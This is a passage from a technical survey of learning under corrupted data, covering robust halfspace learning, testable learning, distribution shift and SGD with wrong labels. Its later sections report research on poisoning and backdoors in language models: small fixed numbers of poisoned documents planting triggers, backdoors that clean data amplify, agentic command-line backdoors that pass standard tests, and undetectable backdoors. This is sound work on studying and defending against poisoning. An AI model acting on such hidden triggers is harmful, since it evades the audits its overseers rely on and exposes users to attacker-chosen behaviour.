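1. Consider all polynomials p of degree up to k for which the average of |p| on the reference sample is small. Remove any training input at which one of them is extremely large.
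2. Find the polynomial in this family with the largest sum over the remaining training inputs, which is a convex problem. If the sum is small, stop.
3. Otherwise, find a cut-off that |p| exceeds at least K times as often in the training data as in the reference sample, remove every training input above it, and go back to step 2.

Such a cut-off must exist, because otherwise |p| would exceed every cut-off less than K times as often in the training data as in the reference sample. Its average on the training data would then be less than K times its small average on the reference sample, and the filter would already have stopped. Each removal takes out at least K examples for every clean one, so when K is large, the filter removes few clean examples.

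To see why regression now works, let p be a polynomial that closely approximates the true ±1 function on clean data. Then p² − 1 is close to zero on average, and the filter ensures that its average over the remaining training data is also small. Bad examples at which |p| exceeds 2 can therefore add little to the regression error. The other bad examples make up at most about a fraction η of the data and add at most 3 each. This gives an error of order η + ε, and a more careful argument gives 2η + ε.

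The result closed a long-standing gap. Researchers had widely believed that approximation by low-degree polynomials was enough only for label noise. The result requires the tails of polynomials to fall fast enough, which they do for Gaussian inputs and independent bits. For intersections of k halfspaces, the running time is about d^(log(k)/ε⁸), compared with d^(k⁶/ε⁴) for an earlier algorithm that guaranteed only 4η + ε. The dependence on k is far better, but the factor of 1/ε⁸ in the exponent is 100 million when ε = 0.1.

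### Randomised predictors reach η

The argument for the 2η limit has a loophole. At x*, the learner can toss a coin. It is then wrong half of the time on inputs of probability 2η, so its error is η whichever function is true. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, worked out how much randomised predictors gain in general. For η = 5%, and leaving out the extra ε, the best possible error rates on clean data are:

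| Corruption | Fixed predictor | Randomised predictor | Randomised, with known input distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded contamination | 10% | 7.5% | 5% |
| Labels only | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Malicious noise | 5.3% | 2.6% | – |

For the last column, the learner can use a sample of clean unlabelled inputs instead of a full description of the input distribution, though this sample must be somewhat larger than the labelled one. If no single input has noticeable probability, as with Gaussian inputs, the learner can make all its random choices in advance and return a fixed function with about the same error. The 2η limit therefore comes entirely from inputs that occur repeatedly, whose labels a practical system could often memorise.

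For every function c in the class, Blanc's method determines how much corruption it would have taken to produce the observed data if c were the true function. It then looks for a predictor whose error relative to each c is at most that amount plus ε. Since the actual corruption is at most η, the predictor's error relative to the true function is at most about η. Clean inputs help the learner measure corruption because they can be used to estimate how often each kind of input should occur. The learner needs this information to detect that the adversary has removed some kinds of input and added others, whereas label disagreements are visible in the training data.

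When contamination was bounded and the input distribution was known, the search for such a predictor was not efficient, even for a learner that could always find the function with the fewest disagreements. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) replaced the search with a sequence of rounds.

1. Keep a weighted mixture of candidate functions. The predictor for the round is their weighted majority vote.
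2. Compare the vote's error relative to each candidate with the corruption that this candidate would imply.
3. Shift weight towards candidates for which the error is larger than the implied corruption, and start the next round.
4. At the end, answer each new input with the vote from a randomly chosen round.

A lemma of Blanc's ensures that in every round, the error exceeds the implied corruption by at most ε on average over the mixture. Standard results on this kind of reweighting extend the bound to each individual candidate, averaged over the rounds. The candidates include the true function, which the learner never identifies.

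For halfspaces and many other classes, polynomials replace the candidates, and a version of the polynomial filter runs inside each round. GPT-6 Astra completed the proof for this part. On Gaussian inputs or uniform random bits, learning a halfspace to error η + ε takes time d^Õ(1/ε²), where the tilde hides logarithmic factors, which nearly matches the time for label noise alone. This is polynomial in d for any fixed ε, but for d = 100 and ε = 0.1 it is about 10²⁰⁰ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Allowing a larger error can make learning much faster. *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube* (2025) gives an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in both d and 1/ε, with an error of ε plus some fixed power of η.

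All of these algorithms for η + ε need the clean unlabelled sample, which is a restriction for anyone whose only data come from the source the adversary has corrupted.

### More bad examples than good ones

Under heavy contamination, the adversary may add so many examples that the clean ones are a minority. Klivans and colleagues showed in 2025 that learning is still possible if some function in the class fits most of the combined dataset. Let Q be the ratio of all examples to clean ones, and let OPT be the best error rate that the class achieves on the combined data. Their algorithm guarantees an error of at most Q·OPT + ε on clean data. Suppose there are 1,000 clean examples and 1,000 added ones, and the best function is wrong on 20 of the 2,000. Then Q = 2, OPT = 1% and the bound is 2% + ε, because all 20 mistakes may be on clean examples. If the adversary instead labels the added examples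 so that nothing in the class fits them, OPT is large and the bound is too weak to be very useful.

The algorithm relies on a pair of sandwiching polynomials, one at least as large as the target at every input and the other at most as large. The average gap between them is small on clean inputs, and the filter makes it small on the remaining training data too. Since the target always lies between the two polynomials, both are then close to it on that data. An ordinary approximating polynomial is not enough because it is close to the target only on typical clean inputs, and most of the data may now lie elsewhere.

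Some classes, such as monotone functions of d bits, have good approximating polynomials but no good sandwiching ones. A function is monotone if changing a bit from −1 to 1 never lowers its output. Learning monotone functions takes time 2^Õ(√d) under bounded contamination, but Klivans and colleagues prove that it takes time 2^Ω(d) under heavy contamination.

### Testing the assumption instead of making it

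Most of these guarantees assume that the clean inputs are Gaussian or similarly well behaved, and a user may have no way of knowing whether that is true. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan (2022), in *Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms*, proposed pairing the learner with a tester that looks at the data first. The pair has to meet two requirements:

- If the inputs really come from the assumed distribution, the tester accepts with high probability.
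- On any data at all, it is unlikely that the tester accepts and the learner then misses its guarantee of OPT + ε.

Under the second requirement, accepted inputs need not follow the assumed distribution, so the tester has to check only the properties that the learner uses. This matters because no finite sample can establish that inputs are Gaussian in the usual statistical sense (total variation distance). Even for uniform random bits, such a test takes order 2^(d/2)/ε² examples, which is more than 10¹⁵ for d = 100.

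For halfspaces, these are the low-degree moments, the averages of all products of up to k coordinates. The tester estimates each moment and compares it with the Gaussian value. The average of any power of w·x up to the k-th is a combination of these moments, so one set of estimates covers every direction w. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that if the moments match closely enough, the inputs have light tails and do not concentrate in any thin slab, just like Gaussian inputs. Low-degree polynomials then approximate every halfspace well on these inputs, which is what polynomial regression needs.

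Non-Gaussian inputs can pass a moment test. Independent ±1 bits have the same moments as a standard Gaussian vector up to degree 3 and first differ at degree 4, where the average of xᵢ⁴ is 1 instead of 3. A learner that needs moments to match only up to degree 3 can safely use these inputs.

The original test and learner for halfspaces took time d^Õ(1/ε⁴). A follow-up paper the same year reduced this to d^Õ(1/ε²), about the time the learner takes without a test. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) attributes much of the later progress to the same combination of moment estimates and polynomial regression.

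Testing the input assumption can make learning much slower. A learner for convex sets on Gaussian inputs takes time d^Õ(√d) for fixed ε, but Rubinfeld and Vasilyan prove that any tester-learner pair needs time 2^Ω(d).

1. Draw N = 2^(cd) Gaussian points for some small constant c, and let the inputs be uniform over just these points. With far fewer than √N examples, repetitions are unlikely and the inputs look exactly like Gaussian ones, so the tester has to accept.
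2. In high dimensions, each of these points is a corner of their convex hull. For any subset of the points, there is therefore a convex set that contains the subset and none of the others.
3. So even if the labels are coin tosses, some convex set fits all of them and OPT is 0. But the learner has seen only a tiny share of the points and can only guess the labels of the rest.

Halfspaces escape this because they are too simple to fit so many random labels.

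A moment test and a polynomial filter both look for polynomials with suspicious averages. A test that finds one rejects the whole dataset, possibly because of a single faraway point, while a filter removes the point and continues. Klivans and colleagues describe learning under heavy contamination as the search version of testable learning, because the learner must find a well-behaved part of the data instead of deciding whether all of it is well behaved. Their filter also gives a tester for functions of a few halfspaces that is tolerant, meaning it must accept even when the inputs are only close to the assumed distribution.

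### Networks and shifted test data

Researchers have since extended these tests to noise assumptions and distribution shift, according to *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (2026), which calls such algorithms "self-certifying". Distribution shift can ruin a predictor even if nobody has corrupted the data.

*Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first efficient algorithms of this kind for networks and squared error. The learner receives labelled training examples and unlabelled test inputs, then either rejects or accepts and returns a predictor. If the training and test inputs have the same distribution, it must accept with high probability. Whenever it accepts, the predictor's root-mean-square error on the test distribution is at most OPT + λ + ε. Here OPT is the smallest root-mean-square error in training, and λ is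 the smallest sum of training and test errors that any one network in the class achieves.

The algorithm treats the network as approximately linear in a set of features, which it builds from both samples using a kernel. The difference between the learned predictor and the best one is a weighted sum u·φ(x) of these features, with mean square uᵀΦu, where Φ is the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ. The tester checks that, for every u, uᵀΦu is at most slightly larger on the test inputs than on the training inputs. If so, two predictors that nearly agree on the training inputs also nearly agree on the test inputs.

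When the training inputs lie in the unit ball and their polynomial tails are light enough, the running times are:

- polynomial in d and 1/ε for one hidden layer of sigmoid neurons,
- polynomial in d times 2^O(1/ε) for a single ReLU neuron, and
- polynomial in d times two to the power of about k^1.5 · 2^(t−1)/ε for networks with t layers, k neurons in the first one, and any activations with slope at most 1.

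With k = 10, t = 3 and ε = 0.1, the last exponent is about 1,260, even without constants and logarithms. The theorems also hold under adversarial label noise. But the training method is kernel regression, not SGD, so the theorems give no guarantee for a network trained in the usual way. The test also cannot detect a change in the labelling rule. Such a change makes λ large, but nobody can compute λ without test labels.

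Rejecting a whole test set because part of it is unfamiliar is often too drastic. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) lets a classifier abstain on individual test inputs, as long as it would abstain on only a small share of the training distribution. Abstaining cannot always make the two distributions match. For example, if the training inputs are uniform between −1 and 1 and the test inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, the classifier must answer on nearly all the test inputs, although their average is 0.5 instead of 0. But no region contains more than twice as much of the test data as of the training data, so the error can at most double.

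The filter enforces a condition of this type. It searches for low-degree polynomials whose average over the test inputs, counting only those the classifier labels 1 or only those it labels 0, is far larger than in training. It then rejects the inputs responsible. Because the filter uses the classifier's predictions, ordinary sandwiching polynomials are enough, whereas earlier work also needed the average squared gap to be small. For a constant number of halfspaces and a wide range of training distributions, this gives the first algorithm with abstention that runs in polynomial time when the accuracy and abstention rate are fixed.

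It is unclear how much faster such algorithms could become. Agnostic learning of halfspaces on Gaussian inputs requires time d^Ω(1/ε²) in the statistical query model, but *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) points out that this bound applies only to learners that reach OPT + ε. A learner that is allowed to reject shifted data only has to meet the looser target that includes λ, so the bound does not directly apply to it.

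## What the corruption theorems say about ordinary network training

Since learning is provably possible from wrong labels and corrupted examples, it is tempting to conclude that ordinary network training is reliable on imperfect data. That would follow only if:

- the algorithm in the theorem is ordinary SGD on a network,
- the real inputs satisfy the theorem's assumption,
- some function in the class nearly fits the clean labels,
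- the corruption affects only a small fraction of the data, and
- a low average error is all the user needs.

Most guarantees for corrupted data fail the first condition because they apply to filtering, polynomial regression or spectral methods. A few theorems come closer to ordinary network training.

### Online SGD with wrong labels

Frei, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Provable Generalization of SGD-trained Neural Networks of Any Width*, analysed plain online SGD on a network with one hidden layer and a leaky ReLU activation with slope α on negative numbers. The width and starting weights are arbitrary, and SGD trains only the hidden layer. The labels are 1 or −1, and an adversary may flip them depending on the input. OPT is the error rate of the best halfspace through the origin.

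If every input lies at least a distance γ from that halfspace's boundary, SGD reaches an error rate of order OPT/γ, up to logarithmic factors. For Gaussian inputs, and for other distributions that have light tails and don't concentrate in thin slabs, the bound is of order √OPT. The proof tracks the hidden weights W over T steps.

1. Let V be a network of length 1 whose neurons all lie along the best halfspace's direction, with signs that match their output weights. A leaky ReLU never has slope zero, so a correctly labelled example away from the boundary moves every neuron towards V. While the error is well above the bound, the inner product of W and V therefore grows in proportion to T.
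2. The derivative of the logistic loss is at most 1 and shrinks on examples that the network already classifies correctly. Each step therefore adds only a bounded amount to the squared length of W, so the length grows no faster than √T.
3. The inner product cannot exceed the length of W. Growth in proportion to T would soon overtake √T, so SGD must reach a low error within a polynomial number of steps.

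A wide enough network could fit random labels, but the bound is the same for every width, so the kernel regime cannot explain the result. Brief training with ordinary SGD can thus resist even adversarial label noise.

The theorem guarantees a good network at some training step, but not necessarily at the last one, and it requires a loss with a bounded derivative, which rules out squared loss. Frei and colleagues mention a 2019 analysis of squared loss with partly switched labels, but it bounds only the training loss. A more important limit is that the theorem compares the network with a halfspace. If the label is the sign of x₁x₂ and the inputs are Gaussian, every halfspace through the origin is wrong half of the time, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee, although a small network can represent the target. The constants are also large. For Gaussian inputs and α = 0.1, the bound drops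 below 50%, the error rate of guessing, only if OPT is below about three in a million.

### Poisoned inputs and the width of the network

Wang, Mianjy and Arora (2021), in *Robust Learning for Data Poisoning Attacks*, also let the adversary change inputs. They began with convex losses and treated every attack as a vector ζₜ that the adversary adds to the gradient at step t. If the weights stay within a ball of radius D, the average of the weights over T steps has an expected excess loss of at most

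5D(G + B)/√T + (2D/T) Σ ‖ζₜ‖,

where G bounds the size of the clean gradients and B the length of any ζₜ. The first term vanishes with more data. The second is proportional to the average corruption per step, so it vanishes only if the total corruption grows more slowly than the number of steps. If D = 1 and the adversary adds a vector of length 1 at 1% of the steps, the second term is 0.02 however long training runs. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm with access to the same gradients can improve on this in general, except by a constant factor.

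Wang and colleagues studied SGD on logistic loss for two-layer networks in the kernel regime, training only the first layer. They assumed that the random features of an infinitely wide network separate the two clean classes with a margin, so the clean data contain no label noise. The adversary knows the whole clean sample but not SGD's random choices. One result allows large changes to individual inputs as long as the changes are small in total, and they treat random label flips separately.

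Theorems in the kernel regime usually require a minimum network width. The theorems here also require a maximum width, which depends on the data. Experiments on real datasets showed the same pattern, which suggests that the limit is not just an artefact of the proof. With poisoned training data, accuracy on clean test data first rose with width and then fell. The width-independent bound of Frei and colleagues does not contradict this, because it covers only wrong labels.

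### Networks that fit every label, right or wrong

In practice, training often continues until the network fits every training label, including the wrong ones. In *Deep lifts*, Madhow and Wang (2026) study such networks without any optimiser, by drawing one uniformly at random from all ReLU networks of width W and depth D that have bounded weights and fit every label to within a small tolerance. Suppose a much smaller network, of width w and depth d, computes the true function.

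1. The small network fits inside the large one. If the biases keep the extra neurons inactive, most of the other weights have no effect and can take any value, and small changes to the copied weights do little harm. A large volume of weight settings therefore computes nearly the right function.
2. A network that is wrong on a fraction t of inputs fits n clean examples with a probability of at most about e^(−tn). The volume of bad networks that fit the data therefore shrinks exponentially as n grows.
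3. Once n is large enough, good networks take up nearly all of the remaining volume, so a random draw is probably good.

The resulting error rate is of order wdWD/n, up to logarithmic factors. For w = 5, d = 3, W = 1,000 and D = 10, that is 150,000/n, although the large network has about 10 million weights.

To handle m adversarially chosen wrong labels, the proof adds narrow spikes to the small network. These reproduce the wrong labels and leave the function almost unchanged elsewhere. The bound becomes W(wD + m)d/n. If a fraction η of the labels is wrong, the error bound cannot fall below about Wη, even ignoring the other factors. For a width of W = 1,000, the bound is informative only if fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong. The bound also holds only over a range of sample sizes, because its logarithmic factors eventually make it grow again.

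Madhow and Wang call this learner unrealistic, and nobody can run it at a realistic size. It is useful to study because its only bias toward simple functions comes from the architecture. The architecture may therefore account for part of the resistance to wrong labels, but the theorem doesn't establish which of the networks that fit the data SGD would find.

### Random errors mostly cancel

Real networks tolerate far more corruption than these bounds allow if the corruption is random. Researchers knew by 2017 that large networks can fit entirely random labels, but in 2018 Rolnick and colleagues found that image classifiers still learn well from very noisy ones. To compare several kinds of model, Peng and Jin (2025), in *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, replaced labels, or the next word fragments (tokens) that a language model has to predict, with random wrong ones.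 They also increased training so that each model still saw the same amount of correct data.

| Model and data | Measure | Clean data | Half wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, web text | test loss | 2.87 | 3.59 |
| Image classifier, ImageNet with 1,000 classes | accuracy | 73.8% | 74.8% |
| Image classifier, ImageNet with 100 classes | accuracy | 64.5% | 45.9% |
| Image classifier, CIFAR-10 | accuracy | 95.3% | 85.4% |
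| Image generator (diffusion), CIFAR-10 | images of the requested class | 94.1% | 40.6% |

Peng and Jin attribute the differences to how much information the model receives about each answer and how much correct data it has in total. Much of the pattern is also what we would expect from models that learned the corrupted data perfectly. A perfect language model would give the correct token half its usual probability and spread the rest over the vocabulary. Halving a probability raises this loss by ln 2, or 0.69, and the measured increase was 0.72. So GPT-2 learned the clean pattern almost as well as before, but it also learned that half of the tokens are random. A perfect image generator would draw the wrong class half of the time, which would reduce 94.1% to about 47%. A perfect classifier would still choose the correct label, because it outputs only the most likely class, and with 1,000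 classes the correct label is still about a thousand times as common as any particular wrong one.

This tolerance depends on the errors being spread across different wrong labels. If slightly more than half of the cats were labeled "dog", the most common label for a cat would be wrong, and a perfect learner would repeat the mistake. The experiments also used unusual training settings. With half the tokens wrong, GPT-2 failed to converge until Peng and Jin made the batches twelve times as large. They attribute the small gain on ImageNet to the extra training.

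Random damage to the inputs cancels in a similar way. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) trained small ReLU networks on three sets of images with ten classes each. The labels were correct, but each pixel had an 80% chance of being random. Accuracy on clean test images was around 70% or higher on all three sets. For infinitely wide networks trained on squared loss, they derived that when nearly all pixels are random, the network assigns an image to the class whose average training image it most resembles. The class signal grows in proportion to the number of examples per class, while the random background grows only with the square root of that number.

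An adversary can make all its errors point the same way, so none of these experiments tells us how networks respond to deliberate poisoning.

### Why the poisoned fraction can mislead

The theorems measure corruption by the fraction η of bad examples, a natural choice for average error. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained pairs of language models with and without random poison and found that the loss of quality on clean text grew roughly as a non-integer power of η. This is surprising because they also proved that the clean loss should rise only by order η² if the poison comes from a fixed distribution and the loss is smooth with a well-defined minimum. Under those conditions, the weights move by an amount of order η, and the clean loss is flat at its minimum.

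Fractional powers also appear in a model of ridge regression where the inputs have heavy tails, controlled by a parameter q, and the learner clips extreme values. A lower clipping level lets in less poison but discards more of the useful rare examples. With the best clipping level and a poisoned fraction η, the excess loss grows like η^(q/(q+2)) if the number of examples is proportional to the dimension, and like η^(2−2/q) if data are plentiful. For q = 4 and η = 0.001, ignoring constants, the excess loss is about 0.01 in the first case and 0.00003 in the second. So even the average damage from a given poisoned fraction can vary several hundredfold with the amount of data.

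For a targeted attack, the number of poisoned examples can matter much more than the fraction. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Most of the larger models trained on proportionally more text, up to 260 billion tokens. The poison created a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In this case, the model produced gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 poisoned documents were enough and 100 were not. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Without the trigger, the models behaved normally.

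Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs meant to teach a model a hidden use of its tools. No backdoor formed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half the data, and backdoors became common from about 1,000. Near this threshold, the outcome depended on the random seed, and the training loss showed no sign of a backdoor. The threshold probably depends on the model and the behaviour, since Souly and colleagues needed far fewer poisoned examples for a simpler behaviour.

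Adding clean data can sometimes make a backdoor stronger. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on 5,000 lists of numbers. Another copy of the model, which had been told to answer in German, wrote the lists, and every prompt contained the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and the model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. Adding 100,000 ordinary lists for other users reduced the poisoned share from 100% to about 5%, but the model then answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others. Training for more steps on the poisoned lists alone did not have this effect.

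The same happened with harmful behaviour and with a small image classifier. Mixing clean examples into data that rewarded cheating raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7%, but only under the system prompt that accompanied the cheating. In the image experiment, 500 mislabelled digits had a white patch. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled digits without the patch raised the error the patch caused on other digits from 9.8% to 60.5%.

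Clarke and colleagues explain this with ridge regression. Suppose the label is 1 if the answer has the unwanted trait and 0 if it doesn't. Every training example has a task feature of size 3, and the poisoned ones also have a trigger feature of size 1. The smallest weights that fit the poisoned examples alone are 0.3 for the task and 0.1 for the trigger, so the task contributes 0.9 of the output and the trigger only 0.1. The trigger therefore has little effect on a different task. Adding clean examples, which have the same task feature but the label 0, forces the task weight towards 0, so the trigger weight has to rise towards 1 to fit the poisoned examples.

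The model thus learns what the trigger means from the contrast with clean data. An audit that trains a model only on a suspicious batch can fail to detect the danger, and a theorem that assumes a smaller η is always safer can fail to account for it.

### Average error and targeted error

Misbehaving on one input in a million raises a classifier's average error by at most one millionth, so a guarantee that the error is at most 1% is no evidence against such behaviour. Guarantees under bounded contamination have the same gap. At the poison rate of 0.00016% in the largest models of Souly and colleagues, a bound of 2η would allow only 0.0003% of extra error, but a reliable backdoor fits easily within that margin if its trigger is rare.

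Squared loss can be more sensitive than classification error, since a mistake adds its probability times its squared size. A mistake of size 1,000 on one input in a million adds 1 to the expected loss. If predictions and labels lie between 0 and 1, a mistake on that input adds at most one millionth, as in classification.

More accuracy would help only if the trigger occurs naturally. To have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million trigger at least once, a tester needs about 3 million random inputs. If the trigger never occurs in clean data, the average error does not include it, but an attacker can still type it in.

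In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues describe backdoors that standard tests did not reveal. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text of several models, then trained the models on clean data to operate a computer's command line. With one kind of trigger, the largest model (4 billion parameters) produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts. It never did so on a standard set of ordinary tasks. On general benchmarks, the poisoned models of this size averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for a clean one. The experiment also showed that a backdoor can survive later training on clean data, a question Souly and colleagues had left open.

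A separate model covers attacks on a particular test input. The adversary sees the training set and the test input, then replaces a fraction η of the training examples. *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues, 2022) proves that if some function in the class fits the clean labels exactly, the best achievable error is of order η times the VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way.

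To see where this factor comes from, suppose there are 100 equally likely inputs with arbitrary labels, so the VC dimension is 100. A training set of 10,000 examples contains each input about 100 times, and with η = 1% the adversary can change 100 examples. An adversary who doesn't know the test input can make two inputs ambiguous by flipping half the labels of each, which limits the damage to about 2% of inputs. An adversary who knows the test input can flip all of its labels. This works for any test input, so the learner can be wrong every time.

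Networks usually have a VC dimension at least as large as their number of weights. With 13 billion weights, a bound of this form is uninformative even at η = 0.00016%. The lower bound uses specially chosen data, so it does not imply that an attack on every input would succeed.

When no function fits the clean labels exactly, the learner must also be randomised. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, explain why with a single input whose label is a coin toss. A deterministic learner switches from predicting 0 to predicting 1 at some share of heads. If the coin's bias is close to that point, changing a few tosses can produce either prediction, so an adversary who knows the test label can force a mistake almost every time. A randomised learner can instead raise its probability of predicting 1 gradually over a range of width √η, so changing a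 fraction η of the tosses alters its prediction with probability only about √η.

For a class of VC dimension d, Chornomaz and colleagues prove that the best achievable excess error is of order √(dη), up to logarithmic factors. With d = 100 and η = 0.01%, √(dη) is 0.1, which is five hundred times the 2η bound on average error. Their learner draws a function at random and is much more likely to draw one that fits the data well. It has no bound on running time and is not SGD.

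### Backdoors that inspection cannot reveal

Perhaps a user could inspect the finished network instead of relying on a theorem about its training. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved that this cannot work in general if the adversary trains the model. Their theorem covers deep networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a fixed random Gaussian matrix that compresses n input numbers to m.
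- The remaining layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers from a limited range, such as pixel values.

The dishonest trainer changes only how the random first layer is generated, and keeps a secret vector z. Adding z to any input x leaves the network's output almost unchanged, even though x + z may be very different from x. Under standard assumptions about the hardness of lattice problems, nobody without z can efficiently find two inputs whose outputs are nearly as close. The advantage of knowing z grows roughly like 2^(n/m).

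The honest and dishonest procedures produce almost the same distribution over networks, including all their weights. The difference is of order √(m/n), up to logarithms, and it limits how well any test can tell the two procedures apart, even with unlimited computing power. For n/m = 10,000, the difference is about 1%, ignoring logarithms. Earlier constructions, by Goldwasser and colleagues in 2022, were undetectable only to efficient tests, and those that remained so when the user could see the weights covered only networks with one hidden layer.

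This also limits what any learning guarantee can rule out. If honestly trained networks have a low average error with high probability, then so do backdoored ones, with a probability that differs by at most about √(m/n). The same holds for any other property that a theorem might prove about the trained weights. Honestly trained networks almost always contain such vectors too, but nobody knows what they are.

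The backdoor's secret makes the network treat different inputs as alike. This could disguise a harmful input as a harmless one, but it does not let the trainer make the network produce any output they choose. The result also assumes that the trainer controls the randomness of training, which someone who only poisons data does not.

### Training without a theorem

Training can be reliable without a guarantee. The theorems give sufficient conditions, often with very loose constants. The bound of Frei and colleagues becomes uninformative at a few wrong labels per million, but Peng and Jin's ImageNet classifier worked well with half of its labels wrong. The two results are compatible because the classifier's label errors were random rather than adversarial, but a learner that faces random errors does not need a guarantee against adversarial ones. Hardness theorems do not rule out success either,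 since they show only that for some targets or datasets, no efficient method succeeds.

Poisoning also fails in many cases. Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents were too few for poisoning to succeed in their experiments, and that continued training on clean data slowly weakened one kind of backdoor. No current theorem predicts these thresholds for ordinary networks, so researchers have to measure them, and the results may not carry over to other models or behaviours.

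Average error is much easier to check than to guarantee in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, the error rate on 10,000 fresh test examples is within 1.4 percentage points of the true rate with 95% probability. This holds for any network, training method and input distribution, even if an adversary chose the training data. The test examples must be clean, independent of training and drawn from the distribution on which people will use the network. A user who cares only about average error can therefore rely on this test even when nobody can analyse the network's training. But like a theorem about average error, the test does not rule out errors on inputs that contain a rare trigger.
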